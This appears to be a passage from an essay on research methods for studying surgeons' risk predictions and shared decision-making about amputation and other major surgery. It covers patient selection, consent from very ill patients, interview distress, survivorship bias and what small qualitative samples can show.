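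Researchers can't analyse hundreds of consultations this closely, so they have to choose which to study. In *Delayed standard care in diabetic foot ulcers*, a 2026 study, researchers took a first look at the numbers, then picked 16 patients to interview. They chose patients who could help explain the main patterns and included contrasting cases, such as people who had accepted an amputation promptly and people who had at first refused. A trial of a prediction tool could likewise pick the patients about whom surgeon and tool disagreed most, including some for whom the surgeon changed her estimate a lot and some for whom she didn't change it at all.

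Researchers should first interview the surgeon before anyone knows the outcome, because a death makes almost any pessimistic estimate look like good judgement. They can interview her again afterwards to ask what she makes of the result. OSIRIS's *Staff Information Sheet* (2019), from a British research programme on decisions about high-risk surgery, describes this kind of follow-up. Researchers recorded each clinician with up to five patients, then asked for a final interview three to six months after the decision.

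### Research with people who are very ill

A patient with sepsis may be confused, and one on strong painkillers may agree to be recorded and then forget. PERCEIVE excluded anyone who could not give informed consent, and its researchers approached patients only if there was enough time and the clinical team thought it appropriate. Lightstone and colleagues excluded people with cognitive impairment and those having emergency surgery. These rules protect patients, but they exclude the consultations in which risk is hardest to explain. A study with such rules would probably not have recorded the patient who agreed to an amputation, forgot, and woke up in distress.

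Asking for consent earlier and more than once would help. Patients with worsening circulation often attend vascular clinics for months, so a nurse there could ask for permission to record any later discussion of amputation. Lightstone and colleagues obtained written consent before the operation and confirmed it three days afterwards. The law in England and Wales allows some research with people who lack the capacity to consent, under strict conditions that include consulting someone who knows the patient.

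The patient should also know exactly what the researchers will do. OSIRIS's *Patient Consent Form* (2019) has separate items for observing consultations, filming them, quoting from them, and interviewing the clinical team about the patient's care. The last item matters when researchers replay a consultation to a surgeon, because the recording is also about the patient. NIHR's *How to share decision making about major surgery* reports that the completed study included 50 patients and carers and 36 clinicians at five hospitals. So researchers can film decisions about major surgery with frail patients, though heart, joint and bowel operations often leave more time for consent than an infected leg does.

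Interviews about predictions can cause distress in a way that other interviews don't. If a patient chose not to hear his risk of dying, an interviewer who asks how he felt about "the 40%" reveals it. Interviewers should therefore check the recording of the consultation first and begin with open questions. PERCEIVE's interviews were all by telephone, which spares patients a journey but prevents the interviewer from seeing that someone is exhausted or in tears. Replaying the consultation could also make an amputee hear devastating news again, so it may be kinder to replay it only to the surgeon.

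Researchers can avoid burdening patients by using simulated ones. In *Effect of a prediction tool and communication skills training on communication*, 31 clinicians from 11 Dutch centres held simulated consultations about cancer of the stomach or gullet. The clinicians gave more precise information about treatment outcomes after receiving a prediction tool and training. The design can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the training, and clinicians may speak more carefully to simulated patients than to real ones.

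Interviews after an operation miss patients who have died or are too ill to take part. Lightstone and colleagues planned their interviews for five to ten days after the operation, but one of the 13 patients died before being interviewed and another developed severe delirium. Prout and colleagues acknowledge that they did not interview the relatives of patients who had died. The finding that most patients thought they had made the right decision therefore comes only from those who were alive and well enough to be interviewed. Bereaved relatives could describe what happened, but they might not know what the patient thought. A recorded consultation preserves the patient's own words even if the patient later dies or becomes too ill to interview, which makes PERCEIVE's unpublished recordings more valuable. The consent form should state whether researchers may keep a recording after the patient's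 death.

Some of the professionals interviewed for PERCEIVE belonged to the study team, so their own colleagues were questioning them. A surgeon may not want to tell a colleague who studies shared decision-making that she rarely shares decisions, although some surgeons were frank, including one who called shared decision-making an "academic construct". Using an interviewer from outside the team would be an easy improvement, and Prout and colleagues could have reported how many interviewees belonged to the team. Professionals who join a study of prediction are also probably keener on tools than most, which makes their low use of tools, if anything, more striking.

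Linked data could be used against a surgeon in a complaint. For example, a file might show that the surgeon privately estimated a risk of 35% but told the patient "one in five", and that the patient died. The OSIRIS consent form warns patients that regulators and the hospital may look at study data, and surgeons need the same warning. If surgeons worry about how their data could be used, they may give safer estimates or speak more guardedly, and the study would then have changed the behaviour it was meant to observe.

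### Can a few cases say anything general?

PERCEIVE's 38 interviewees, from three hospitals, can't show how common an interpretation or practice is across vascular care. Suppose five of 20 surgeons mistake a one-year risk for a 30-day risk. Even if researchers had chosen the 20 at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 49%. In practice, researchers choose interviewees for their knowledge or variety, which makes the percentage an even less reliable estimate.

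Small samples are much more useful for detecting a problem than for estimating how common it is. If one surgeon in ten makes a particular mistake, a random sample of 20 surgeons has an 88% chance of including at least one who does. By listening to her think aloud, a researcher may also discover how the mistake arises, perhaps because the word "mortality" appears on the screen without a time period. The usual defence of qualitative research is that it identifies mechanisms like this one, and the same screen could mislead surgeons in hospitals that no researcher has visited.

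The defence is sound, but one case shows only that a mechanism can operate, not whether it is common or affects patients. Clinicians may also be wrong about their own reasons or, like the Utrecht anaesthetists, unable to give any. Researchers could next run an experiment, adding the time period to the screen for a random half of surgeons to see whether those surgeons misread the prediction less often and rely on it more.

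PERCEIVE's researchers stopped recruiting when new interviews produced no new themes. This rule is common, but it covers only the kinds of people already interviewed. Another survivor from the same three hospitals might add nothing, but a first interview with a bereaved daughter might add a great deal, as might one with a surgeon in a hospital where a physiotherapist joins every consultation about amputation. Finding the same mechanism in such different places gives more reason to expect it elsewhere than finding it in 20 more interviews at the original hospitals.
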